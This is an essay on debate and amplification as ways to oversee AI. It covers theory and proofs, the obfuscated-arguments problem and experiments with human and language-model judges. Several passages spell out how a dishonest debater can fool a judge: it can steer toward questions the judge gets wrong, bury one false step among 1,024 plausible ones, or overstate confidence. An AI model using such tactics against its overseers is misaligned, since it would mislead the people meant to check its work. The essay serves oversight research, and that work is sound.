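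Suppose μ picks each of the list's 1,024 positions with equal probability, ε is 1%, and the additions are reliable. Bob can then reject ten positions. Alice can no longer benefit from the smudged 7 at position 417, because Bob can correct the misreading. But he can also change the number at position 700 from 202 to 203, which makes the correct total of 518,294 look wrong. Alice therefore can't defend any exact total, though she can still defend the claim that the total is above 500,000. If every number is between 0 and 1,000, and the judge refuses answers outside that range, rewriting ten of them can lower the total by at most 10,000, to about 508,000. The total stays above 500,000 even if H also misreads position 417.

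Asking more questions doesn't necessarily protect an exact total. With five separate records of every number, there are 5,120 look-ups, and Bob can reject 51 of them. He needs to reject only three of the five look-ups for a single number to outvote the other two.

A commenter described a more general version of this problem, in which H is a device that can always determine whether a program will eventually stop, and Alice and Bob debate whether some program T stops. If μ treats all programs alike, only a tiny fraction of the questions are relevant to T. Bob can overrule the device on all of them, so Alice wins only if she can prove her claim without it. The example assumes that Bob chooses what to reject after he hears the question, as in the more detailed protocol Irving outlines. An argument is robust in the required sense only if it draws on many questions, or on questions that are common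 under μ.

### Which questions count

The argument therefore depends on μ, for which UK AISI considers two candidates: the *natural* distribution of questions that people normally receive, and the *induced* distribution of questions that reach H in debates between trained debaters. The two may be very different.

If H correctly answers 99% of a million equally likely natural questions, the debaters might learn to ask only about the other 10,000, so that H is wrong every time. In an ordinary debate, H's low error rate on natural questions would then give no protection. Bob's power to reject questions doesn't solve the problem. If the 1% limit on rejections refers to natural questions, he can reject all 10,000 and decide every answer himself, so H's judgment has no effect.

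Measuring errors against the induced distribution avoids this mismatch, and developers can learn that distribution by watching the trained debaters. But G is then a much stronger assumption. A debater who benefits from H's mistakes will steer toward questions H gets wrong, so H may make far more mistakes in debates than in everyday life.

Even with a suitable μ, Bob can't write down his classifier, because it has to cover far too many questions. Irving borrows a solution from cross-examination. After the debaters receive the question, the developer saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff. Before each question goes to H, Cliff decides whether to reject it, and the developer then resets him so that he remembers nothing. Alice and Bob both continue from a point after Cliff was saved, so they know which questions he will reject. To enforce the limit, the developer tests Cliff on random questions from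 μ. With ε at 1%, he should reject about ten questions in a thousand, and if he rejects thirty, he is probably exceeding the limit.

Cliff would have to work out a great deal before the debate starts, since he must already know which of H's answers to reject. Irving thought it might be possible to build Cliff step by step as the debate moves down the tree, but didn't know how. Different branches can lead to the same question, so it isn't enough to give each branch its own share of the rejections.

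### Measuring the error rate

The same commenter asked how anyone could measure ε experimentally. To count H's mistakes, researchers need to know the right answers, and for many important questions they have no independent way to get them.

One reply was that researchers can sometimes get better answers, for example by using larger teams with more expertise and more time. If they know μ, they can draw a sample of questions and compare these answers with H's. If the experts overturn four of H's answers in a sample of 200, that suggests an error rate of about 2%. This is useful evidence, but it misses every mistake the experts also make, and those are the systematic mistakes that are hardest to discover in any other way.

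The other suggestion was to choose ε by how well the system performs. Developers would raise it until the debates stopped making progress on some valuable task, such as AI safety research, then lower it a little. The reply admitted that this option "isn't amazing". Developers would learn how many mistakes their protocol can tolerate while remaining useful, but not how many H makes. If they settle on 1% and H is wrong on 3% of the questions, Bob can't correct all of H's mistakes, and Alice may win with a false claim that depends on the mistakes he leaves uncorrected.

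## What a proof that a procedure exists does and does not establish

Suppose the objections about persuasive texts, unsplittable problems and human mistakes all had good answers, so that some M(H) would give the right verdict if anyone ran it in full. Nobody ever will, but a proof of this could still be useful. It could refute the claim that people can't possibly evaluate work beyond their own abilities, help researchers discard schemes that fail even with unlimited resources, or give developers a target to approximate.

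### Refuting, screening and approximating

One example is enough to refute the claim that a judge can't check answers it couldn't have found alone, so refutation is the use that requires the least from a proof. The theorem that debate reaches PSPACE provides such an example only if P and PSPACE differ, which nobody has proved. If they were equal, a polynomial-time judge could solve the same problems without any debaters.

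Brown-Cohen and colleagues' work on how much a judge must read gives an example that needs no such conjecture. The task is to decide whether a row of 1,024 bits contains an odd number of ones. Changing any single bit changes the answer, so a lone judge has to read all 1,024 and learns nothing about the answer from reading only some of them. In a debate where Bob points to an error in Alice's written-out calculation, the judge can settle the answer by reading only 13 bits, provided the debaters are perfect. A skeptic can still doubt that real people and AI systems would behave like this.

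Hubinger's ranking of the procedures can't rule out any scheme, because its entries are lower bounds. To screen out a scheme, researchers would have to prove that every strategy available to H fails, even with optimal models.

A scheme that fails at the optimum may still work for weaker models. For example, when a model is trained on human approval, the text that people would rate most highly might be manipulative, but a weak model won't find it. Failure at the optimum therefore matters mainly for powerful systems. Irving, who now runs research at an alignment organization called Resolution, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he values theory for this reason, because it lets researchers model superintelligent systems before such systems exist to experiment on. He also said that nobody can currently prove, even in a toy setting, that the oversight methods now in use would work reliably at scale.

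Passing the screen means little if the model leaves out the cause of failure. For example, a losing debater might try a risky lie that fools one judge in ten. The usual proofs can't represent this gamble, because their judge is a deterministic algorithm that either always accepts a given lie or always rejects it.

A procedure used as a training target has to meet the strictest standard. Irving describes amplification and debate as ways to evaluate a large computation faster than by following every branch. He then asks whether all perturbations of the full computation are safe, and whether training for debate produces one of them. A correctness proof usually covers only the unperturbed computation. A systematic human bias could make the computation unsafe regardless of training. Irving worries about this especially when organizations use such schemes to oversee automated safety research, because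 people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists what developers would need besides the debate game: guarantees that training explores enough strategies, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. Even then, it claims sufficient safety only for low-stakes uses, and only if training continues while the system is in use.

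### Policies that nobody could build

A commenter under Hubinger's 2020 post argued that the proofs can't support safety claims about real systems at all. The argument concerns equilibrium policies, meaning the ways of answering that models would have if training had nothing left to improve. It runs as follows:

1. Nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P.
2. At equilibrium, models trained by HCH-like schemes, debate, market making or recursive reward modeling would solve problems outside P.
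3. So nobody can build a machine that follows these equilibrium policies.
4. The existing arguments for the safety of these schemes are about their equilibrium policies.
5. So these arguments don't show that the models developers would actually get are safe.

Premise 1 is false if taken literally. Another commenter pointed out that any laptop can run an exponential-time program on a small input. The argument's author replied that "can" meant "can in practice". The premise is plausible on that reading, because an exponential-time program soon becomes impractical to run as the input grows.

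For market making and weak HCH, premise 2 rests on the proven result that P is smaller than EXP. For debate, it depends on the conjecture that P and PSPACE differ. In every case, it applies only to the hardest problems for which H could use the scheme. If H uses market making to total 1,024 numbers, the optimal forecaster only has to add, which a laptop can do. Step 3 therefore holds only for some uses of a scheme. It holds for a general assistant that people can ask anything, because its equilibrium policy would include correct answers to questions that no machine could settle.

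The same point answers the commenter's further claim that it is bad news when a scheme reaches a very large class. A scheme that reaches EXP also reaches everything in P. H can use an easier strategy for the easier problems, so the scheme's greater reach doesn't make those problems harder to train for.

Premise 4 was accurate in 2020, though later proofs limit the honest debater's computing power. The conclusion follows for the hard cases, but it shows only that an argument for safety is missing, not that the trained models would be dangerous.

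Rohin Shah agreed that real models won't reach the optimum and that people can't solve every problem in P. He still thought the proofs were worth having, and compared them to convergence proofs in reinforcement learning. Some learning algorithms provably find the best policy if they keep a table entry for every situation and repeatedly try every action in each situation. Developers replace the table with a neural network, which generally loses the guarantee, and then adjust the algorithm by experiment. Shah trusted an algorithm developed this way much more than one that never had a proof.

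This is a good argument for screening, but the comparison is weaker because it is harder to notice when a departure from an oversight proof has done damage. A developer who trains a system to play a video game can see from the score whether the adjusted algorithm works. People want oversight schemes for work that has no such score.

Hubinger accepted that arguments about equilibrium policies don't necessarily apply to real models, but he didn't think this was bad news for the schemes. He thought it meant that researchers need guarantees that hold away from equilibrium. Such a guarantee would limit how often the verdict is wrong when the debaters play slightly less than perfectly.

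The proofs for unbounded debate contain nothing of the kind, and the gap can be large. Suppose Alice defends a false total for the 1,024 numbers and always puts the whole error in one half, and Bob picks that half 99% of the time. He has to be right ten times in a row, so he wins with probability

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

In a 300-round debate, such as the one about a program with 300 bits of memory, the same Bob would win with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. To win 90% of the time, he would have to be right in 99.965% of the rounds. So even if training brings every move close to optimal, the verdicts on false claims can be almost always wrong.

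Shah also thought some proofs are more informative than others. The proof for debate works by narrowing a disagreement, which is also why people expect debate to encourage honesty in practice. The proofs for HCH and market making work by having the scheme simulate a Turing machine, and he doesn't expect anyone to use these schemes that way. If he is right, a researcher learns more from how a proof works than from the size of the complexity class it reaches.

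### Growth rates and fixed limits

The argument about equilibrium policies has another problem, which Shah turned into a dilemma. If humans can solve every problem in P, and machines can't solve anything outside P, then machines can't solve any problem that humans can't. Since machines obviously can, one of the two assumptions must go. Shah rejected the one about humans, and he had a counterexample in each direction:

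- He can find values that make a logical formula true if it has fewer than ten clauses, although the general problem is among the hardest in NP.
- He can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P.

Complexity classes describe only how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the input. People have fixed limits on their time and memory, so a task in a harder class can be easier for them at the sizes they face. A judge who needs *n*³ steps to check a document of *n* words needs a trillion steps for 10,000 words. A procedure that needs 2 to the power of *n*/1000 steps grows exponentially, but it needs only 1,024 steps for the same document and becomes slower than the judge only beyond about 46,500 words.

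Membership in P also means only that a fast algorithm exists, not that anyone knows it. One commenter imagined an AI system that designs a clever new method for calculating the efficiency of a wind turbine. The problem may already have been in P, even though nobody had written the program. Much of the work that people would want to oversee could likewise be superhuman without being outside P. The list of 1,024 numbers is a small example.

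*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes the 2018 theorem as a result about a computationally limited human. Strictly, the theorem is about a polynomial-time algorithm, and applying it to people requires a separate reason to think that the judge's part is small enough for them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues provide part of that reason with a numerical bound for circuits, under which the judge reads at most 43 bits for a computation with a trillion gates. But their result for everything that debate can decide efficiently, like the 2018 theorem, gives only a growth rate, which leaves out a constant factor that may be large.

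### When the judge is a black box

The proofs also differ in whether they still work when part of the judge is a person. An interactive proof is an exchange in which a powerful but untrusted system, the prover, tries to convince a weak judge. In June 2025, Irving argued that a result about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it relativises, meaning that it still holds when all parties can consult the same black box O. The black box stands for the human oracle H.

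IP is the class of problems for which one prover can convince a polynomial-time judge who uses random numbers. The 1992 theorem about a single untrusted system, IP = PSPACE, doesn't relativise. A small example shows why. Suppose a prover claims that exactly three of the four settings of *x* and *y* make "x or y" true. A judge could check all four, but 300 variables would have 2³⁰⁰ settings, so the proof uses algebra. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so only remainders after division by 101 matter.

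1. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and replace "x or y" with *p*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* − *xy*, which has the right value in all four cases. The prover now claims that the four values add up to 3.
2. The prover sends the polynomial *g*(*x*) = *p*(*x*, 0) + *p*(*x*, 1), which is *x* + 1. The judge confirms that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 1 + 2 = 3.
3. The judge picks a random number from 0 to 100 for *x*, say 7. The prover now has to show that *p*(7, 0) + *p*(7, 1) is *g*(7) = 8.
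4. The prover sends *p*(7, *y*) = 7 − 6*y*. The judge confirms that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 8, picks a random number for *y*, and checks the polynomial there against the original formula.

A prover who claims that all four settings work must send a false polynomial in step 2, such as 2*x* + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the false polynomial agrees with the true one for at most one of the 101 choices of *x*. For any other choice, the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. Whatever the prover does, it escapes detection in both rounds with probability at most 2/101. The full proof handles "there exists" and "for all" in a similar way, with extra steps that keep the polynomials simple.

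Step 4 requires the judge to work out "x or y" when *x* is 7, which is easy with a formula. But suppose the statement were "Hugh would accept this contract", where *x* and *y* indicate whether two optional clauses are included. Hugh can judge all four versions of the contract, but he can't answer the method's question of whether he would accept it when *x* is 7, because that question makes no sense to him.

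No other method can fill this gap in general. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1997), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, proved that IP and PSPACE differ for almost all black boxes. They showed that interactive proofs with a single prover don't cover even coNP, the class of problems for which every *no* has a short certificate. Suppose a prover claims that the box answers no to all 2³⁰⁰ questions of a certain length, when it actually answers yes to one. If the judge tries a million random questions, the chance of finding that one is less than 10⁻⁸⁴. The judge can't trust the prover to point it out, and the prover can otherwise behave exactly as if the claim were true.

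A second debater solves this problem, because Bob can name the question that gets a yes and the judge can then ask it. More generally, in the proof that debate reaches PSPACE, Alice and Bob only choose true or false for each variable. If the judge has to consult the box to evaluate the resulting formula, the box can always answer the question, so the proof still works.

Russell and Sundaram (1993), in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*, stated that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE for every black box, under two conditions that matter in practice. First, questions to the box must count as part of the memory that a PSPACE computation uses. Otherwise the computation could ask exponentially long questions, which no polynomial-time judge could repeat. Second, the judge must be free to read any polynomial number of bits. If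 a fixed power such as *n*² limits the reading for all problems, debate falls short of PSPACE for almost all black boxes, because the decisive question may be longer than the limit. We therefore can't expect the very small reading loads in the work of Brown-Cohen and colleagues when the disputed step is a long question to a human.

Irving compared what it takes to reach three classes with and without a black box:

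| Class | Without a black box | With a black box |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers who may collude but can't talk to each other | Two competing provers, each open to questioning by the other and the judge |
| RE | Two provers who share entangled quantum particles | Two competing provers with pointers to objects of any size |

The NEXP entry on the right is cross-examination. RE contains every problem for which some program eventually confirms every "yes" answer but may run forever when the answer is "no". Irving calls the last row silly because no computer will have unlimited memory.

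In every row, the protocol that relativises requires competing provers. The algebraic proof in the left column protects the judge from a single prover however that prover behaves, but a debate protects the judge only if the opponent plays well. The judge therefore relies much more on optimal play in a debate.

### Checking a system without an opponent

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) look for an alternative to debate because they consider it unrealistic to assume that two AI models have equal abilities and the right incentives to debate, and that one of them is truthful. They accept that a useful proof must relativise, and show that one prover is enough in some cases. An impossibility result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan shows that one prover can't be enough in all cases.

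One case is a *robust* computation, whose output stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the black box's answers change. Suppose a contract review combines 10,000 human judgments, and its verdict would stay the same even if 100 were wrong, so ε is 1%. The prover carries out the whole review and sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of all the questions and answers. The fingerprint commits the prover to this record, because nobody knows a practical way to change an entry without changing the fingerprint. The prover then uses a standard cryptographic method to show that the record leads to the claimed verdict. The judge picks 2/ε = 200 entries at random and asks people those questions.

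If more than 1% of the recorded answers are false, the sample misses all of them with probability at most

(1 − 0.01)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

A sample of 400 would reduce this to about 2%. If 1% or fewer are false, the verdict is right anyway. The number of questions for people doesn't depend on the length of the review, so a million judgments would need no more questions than 10,000 would. This version is secure only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give versions that are secure against provers with unlimited computing power, but these require more work from the judge.

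The exact total of 1,024 numbers isn't robust, since one wrong number changes it. A contract review isn't robust either if a single ruinous clause should lead to rejection. A random sample of 200 out of 10,000 clauses would miss that clause 98% of the time, while a competent opponent would point to it. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people, but they leave open which realistic tasks would be robust enough.

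Their other case needs only one question to the black box, but the box has to behave like a low-degree polynomial and answer questions at points between and beyond the ordinary ones. Anyone who has the data in a database can calculate these extra values, but a person can't be extended in this way, for the same reason that Hugh couldn't judge a clause that is true to degree 7.

In both cases, the judge must have a description of the computation, even if the judge cannot carry it out. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem how to check tasks that nobody knows how to do. The classical proofs for debate have a similar limitation, since they start from a formula or program that defines the right answer. For a question like "Is this research plan a good one?", somebody would first have to specify M.

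### Limits of the machines

Irving presents his test as a heuristic. He hasn't defined exactly what counts as a non-relativising result, and he would welcome an application that broke the rule, because methods that fail the test are often stronger. The test also doesn't apply where a better checker than a human is available, such as Lean for formal proofs.

A protocol that passes may still fail for another reason. In the simplest model, one shared black box represents human intuition and its limits, and the debaters can work out everything else. Real AI systems also have intuitions they can't explain, and may recognize that an argument is probably wrong without being able to find the mistake. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models these limits by adding a second black box for the machines' own judgments. Natural forms of recursive debate then run into obfuscated arguments, even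 though the proof that debate reaches PSPACE relativises.

Theorists didn't predict this failure. Irving told 80,000 Hours that it first appeared in debates between people about physics problems, and that it was easy to describe mathematically once somebody had seen it.

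## Experiments with people acting out the procedures

The physics debates that exposed obfuscated arguments were part of a series of experiments, between about 2018 and 2020, in which people played copies, debaters and judges. Human experts stood in for powerful AI systems. The researchers reasoned that if a set of rules can't get honest answers out of a human expert, it probably won't get them out of a superhuman system either.

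### Judging an argument one step at a time

After its relay programming experiments, which used programming puzzles, Ought tried an easier task. Ought (2020) tested whether people can evaluate a finished argument when each person sees only one step.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then defended the claim, even if it was false, with several subclaims, each backed by quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. The judges never saw the review. One judge might see a single subclaim with its quotations, while another saw the main claim and had to assume the subclaims were true. Ought accepted an argument only if every step passed.

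The analysis covered 49 of these arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with about four steps each. Judges who saw a claim without an argument did no better than chance. With the full arguments, Ought accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. A simpler version, in which quotations supported the main claim directly, reached 65%. The experiment was too small to show whether the difference was real.

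Even the 69% overstates the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the scoring rule after seeing the results. Several judges rated each step, and they often disagreed widely. The best rule took a rating close to the lowest one and passed the step if that rating was above 23%. With the median rating and a threshold of 75%, the same judgments would have given an accuracy of 55%. Ought called the method "brittle in its current form", even for arguments with only a few steps.

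Some false claims survived because no single quotation could refute them. One expert claimed that the film in a review was about high-school activists. The reviewer had called the characters "kids" and "brats", but meant that they were immature adults. The clues to their real age, such as one character's college degree, were scattered through the review, and the second expert could reply only with short quotations.

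The rejected true claims point to a problem with larger trees. If each step of a sound argument passes independently with probability 0.81, a four-step argument passes 43% of the time, close to the share of true claims that Ought accepted. A twenty-step argument would pass only 1.5% of the time. Ought expected deeper trees to do better because each step would be simpler to judge. That could work, but only if each step became much more reliable as the number of steps grew.

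### Physics debates and their changing rules

At OpenAI, Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). One debater argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one, and the judge knew less physics than either. They wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They chose such a high target because they were looking for rules that give honesty a clear advantage, which a small improvement over a baseline wouldn't show.

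The first debates were free-form exchanges of short messages, judged by online workers who tended to rush. Very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate still couldn't reliably tell who was right, because it was so hard to get a clear answer from the dishonest debater. For example, in a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, then asked a different question.

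The researchers responded by changing the rules, and each change tended to reveal another way to cheat. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, list the main ones:

| What went wrong | New rule |
|---|---|
| The dishonest debater dodged questions and steered away from weak points. | Each round is about one disputed claim from the round before. |
| The dishonest debater changed what a phrase meant. | Debaters can cross-examine an earlier copy of their opponent. |
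| Every claim was true, but together they were misleading. | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer. |
| The dishonest debater kept returning to the same question. | Choosing the next topic costs a small part of the debater's score. |
| Debaters gained by overstating their confidence. | Scores depend on how accurate the stated probabilities are. |

As an example of the last problem, suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the actual outcome a higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater scores 0.02 higher than the honest one when the claim is true but 5.3 lower when it is false, which averages to about 0.09 lower per claim.

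Barnes and Christiano also became more selective about judges, accepting only people who correctly answered all five questions on a reasoning test and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The second condition made sure the judges couldn't work out the answers themselves.

### The obfuscated arguments problem

None of these rules stopped one dishonest strategy, the obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater breaks a false argument into many plausible steps, only a few of which are wrong. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither can find the faulty steps efficiently.

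Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is wrong. Bob knows that the conclusion is false but not which step is wrong. If he challenges one at random, he finds the flaw with probability 1/1,000. Otherwise, the judge checks a correct step and Alice wins. For a 90% chance of finding the flaw, Bob would need the judge to check 900 steps, so the debate would save the judge hardly any work.

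Making the judge more suspicious of long arguments doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Alice is honest and her 1,000 steps are all correct. A dishonest Bob can still say that there must be a mistake somewhere but he can't tell where, which is just what an honest Bob would say about the false argument. If the judge believes him, honest debaters lose whenever they need a long argument, but if the judge doesn't, dishonest debaters can win with false ones.

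A few spot checks barely help the judge tell a sound argument from one with a single hidden flaw. Suppose the judge starts out thinking the two are equally likely. After 100 random steps turn out to be correct, the probability of a flaw falls only from 50% to 47%. After 500, it is still 33%.

Such arguments are surprisingly easy to construct. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic for defending any false claim F:

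1. Alice picks an unrelated statement A that has a 50% chance of being true. She claims that A is true and that A implies F. Since F is false, exactly one of these two claims is false, but nobody knows which.
2. To defend A, she picks another such statement, B. She claims that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. If A is true, both claims are true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, depending on B.
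3. She defends "A implies F" in the same way with a third statement, C. She now has four claims, and exactly one is false, with equal probability for each.

If she continues for ten rounds, she has 1,024 claims, one of them false. Bob can check the logic of every split and will find nothing wrong. To find the false claim, he would have to find out whether A, B, C and the rest are true, and Alice can choose statements for which this is hard.

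In physics, the dishonest debater similarly picks an ordinary subclaim that sounds relevant and has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong, then argues that it is true and supports their answer. After many repetitions, the remaining error can be almost anywhere. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct such an argument for every physics question they had studied, though they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

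They also started writing out some honest arguments in full and found that these looked much the same. Each tree already had around 30 claims when it was less than half finished. To favor the honest side at the ends of the branches, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

An expert may still sense that an argument is suspicious. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems might feel that Alice is approaching this one in a needlessly messy way. But the physicist would have trouble convincing a judge, because the feeling comes from experience and may not break down into steps that the judge can check.

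### Why the PSPACE proof gave no warning

The PSPACE proof by Irving and colleagues guarantees that Bob has a winning move against a false argument, but it doesn't limit the work needed to find that move. If Alice's argument has 2³⁰⁰ steps, the proof allows him to examine all of them before he speaks.

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that an AI system could use its own concepts to find the flaw without searching the whole argument. This fails for obfuscated arguments because the dishonest debater can choose steps where those concepts don't help. A system may know from experience that an iceberg won't make a tub overflow, yet have no special insight into which of 1,000 strange claims about buoyancy is wrong.

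The experiments therefore didn't contradict the proof. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that optimal play could be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano added that a dishonest debater can often create this problem on purpose, with an argument in ordinary language that looks honest.

In a simple version of the model from *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, and each takes another 1,000 smaller steps to justify. If Bob can point to the faulty step, Alice only has to justify that one, so she writes about 2,000 steps in total. If he can't, he has to go through the justifications of all 1,000 steps, which contain a million smaller steps.

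Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters can do only polynomial work, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. This class is much like NP, except that the judge may use random numbers and has to be right only with high probability. In practice, the judge can trust only conclusions backed by an argument short enough for a debater to write out in full. Such an argument could still be far too long for a person to read, so debate might still be useful, but it would fall well short of PSPACE.

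Random checks also work for robust arguments, such as the contract review whose verdict would stay the same even if 100 judgments were wrong. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions don't have arguments that are short or robust enough. Later protocols, such as prover-estimator debate, are designed to prevent obfuscation by changing what the debaters must show.

### Debates about texts the judge hasn't read

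Later experiments mostly used questions about long texts, because researchers can make the debaters know more than the judge by letting only the debaters read the text. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges who couldn't see the text did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that may be right or wrong.

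The two results are compatible. The earlier debates were very short and gave the debaters less opportunity to share information from the text with the judge. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, conclude from both teams' work that debate helps only when the debaters know something that the judge doesn't. Parrish and her colleagues also compared debate with no debate, while Michael's team compared it with consultancy. A consultant who defends a wrong answer can leave people worse off than if they had no advice, so debate can beat consultancy even if it isn't very good.

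In fact-checking experiments, Jain and colleagues found that people relied too much on an AI assistant that showed them its verdict, confidence and explanation. Showing only search results and quotations worked better. People used this evidence when it was helpful, and it didn't mislead them when the assistant's own verdict was wrong. But the benefit disappeared as people got more practice.

### People and language models as judges

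If debate mainly passes on information, it might do little for a judge who already has an opinion. Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) tested this with people and language models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about.

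In one pair, about supersonic aircraft, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed will probably choose the false statement.

The researchers recruited people online and kept 507 of their judgments. Each person first gave their view on the general topic, then chose one of the two specific statements and said how confident they were. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with the wrong general view. Participants then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. After the debate, they chose a statement again.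 In the consultancy condition, a single copy defended one of the statements, whether or not it was true, and the participant could ask it questions.

Of the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, 38 were right before and 53 were right after. Nineteen switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy did not make them more accurate, but it raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than after a debate.

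The researchers also tested eight language models as judges. Most already knew many of the answers, so in some experiments the researchers told them to hold a true or false belief about the general topic. The table compares some of the results. The *p*-values, adjusted for the number of tests, give the probability of a change at least this large if the protocol had no effect.

| Judge | Protocol | Right before | Right after | *p* |
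|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, assigned beliefs | Debate | 52.3% | 50.8% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned beliefs | Debate | 50.3% | 60.1% | < 0.001 |

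The paper's title is a little too sweeping, since two of the models in the table clearly improved. But results varied widely between models, and none of the three small open-source models improved significantly. When Claude Sonnet 4 was assigned a belief, debate mostly strengthened that belief. Its accuracy as a judge rose from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and fell from 13% to 8% when it was false.

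### How far to trust the comparison

The improvement among people is encouraging, but they didn't become good judges. Their final accuracy was 53 of 92, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 67%, so they may have done no better than chance. They started below 50%, perhaps because the false statements were so plausible. People with the wrong general view improved most, from 20% to 44%, but most of them still chose the false statement after the debate.

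Debate's advantage over consultancy is also less certain than it appears in the table. If the two protocols led to equally accurate judgments, groups of this size would still differ by nine points or more about a quarter of the time. Debate's advantage is larger when measured by how much each group improved, because its judges started lower.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether people had learned something general about the topic. Another 89 participants read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58% of the time, almost the same rate as people who answered the original question. The researchers took this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the result wasn't significantly better than chance.

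Confidence and voting gave more useful signals. When the researchers pooled people's post-debate judgments and kept only those with a confidence of at least 75, accuracy rose from 61% to 74%. They also put the judges into 72 groups of three after the fact and weighted the votes by confidence, and the groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other made them more confident but no more accurate.

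Discussion was riskier among language models. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority who were right gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong switched to the right answer 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, the pattern reversed, with rates of 11.1% and 27.8%. This supports the concern that copies of Hugh could talk each other into a mistake, but the mixed panels also had varied personas, so the researchers couldn't tell which kind of diversity helped.

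Carro and colleagues are open about several other limits:

- **Simple questions:** The judges needed unfamiliar facts, not long chains of reasoning, so the study says little about the complex work that oversight is meant for.
- **Unverified statements:** The researchers wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts check them. One of the "true" general claims is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, which depends heavily on what counts as an organ.
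- **A small gap in ability:** Some of the models that acted as judges were nearly as capable as the debaters, which may have left debate little room to help.
- **Conflicting instructions:** The models with assigned beliefs had to answer from that perspective but also revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. Some may have been following instructions instead of weighing the arguments.

The models and people also started with very different levels of accuracy. A model that already gets 85% of the answers right can lose more accuracy to a persuasive false argument than a person who is guessing. The researchers therefore can't say whether people are better at judging debates or had more to learn from them.

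### What people can and can't stand in for

People can test short trees well. Ought's judges struggled with arguments of about four steps, and people debating physics questions found ways to cheat that no theorem had covered. A problem that appears with a few cooperative participants will probably appear in larger trees, unless AI systems are much better than people at the step that failed.

Depth is harder to test because a tree for a serious research question could need millions of people. Small experiments also can't show whether rare mistakes would add up or cancel out over hundreds of levels.

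People can't be copied either, so cross-examination needed a substitute for the copy. In one version, Barnes and colleagues let a debater go back to an earlier point if the opponent gave an unexpected answer. In another, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered the questions. The first version works only if both debaters cooperate, because a losing debater could keep going back forever.

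The most serious gap is that human debaters may not play optimally. If a dishonest debater wins reliably, the rules are broken, since a stronger debater could use the same trick, but even if honest debaters keep winning, a better liar might still beat them. Barnes and colleagues therefore tried to break their own rules, and even let the dishonest debater choose which dispute to pursue. Carro and colleagues instead assigned each debater a statement in advance. This tested debate on typical false claims, whereas a system trained to win would look for the false claims that people are most likely to believe.

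## Proofs for debaters with limited computing power

An honest debater who can't find the flaw in a false argument will lose, even if unlimited computing power would reveal the flaw. The PSPACE proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes both debaters have unlimited power. Since 2023, theorists have looked for rules under which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation.

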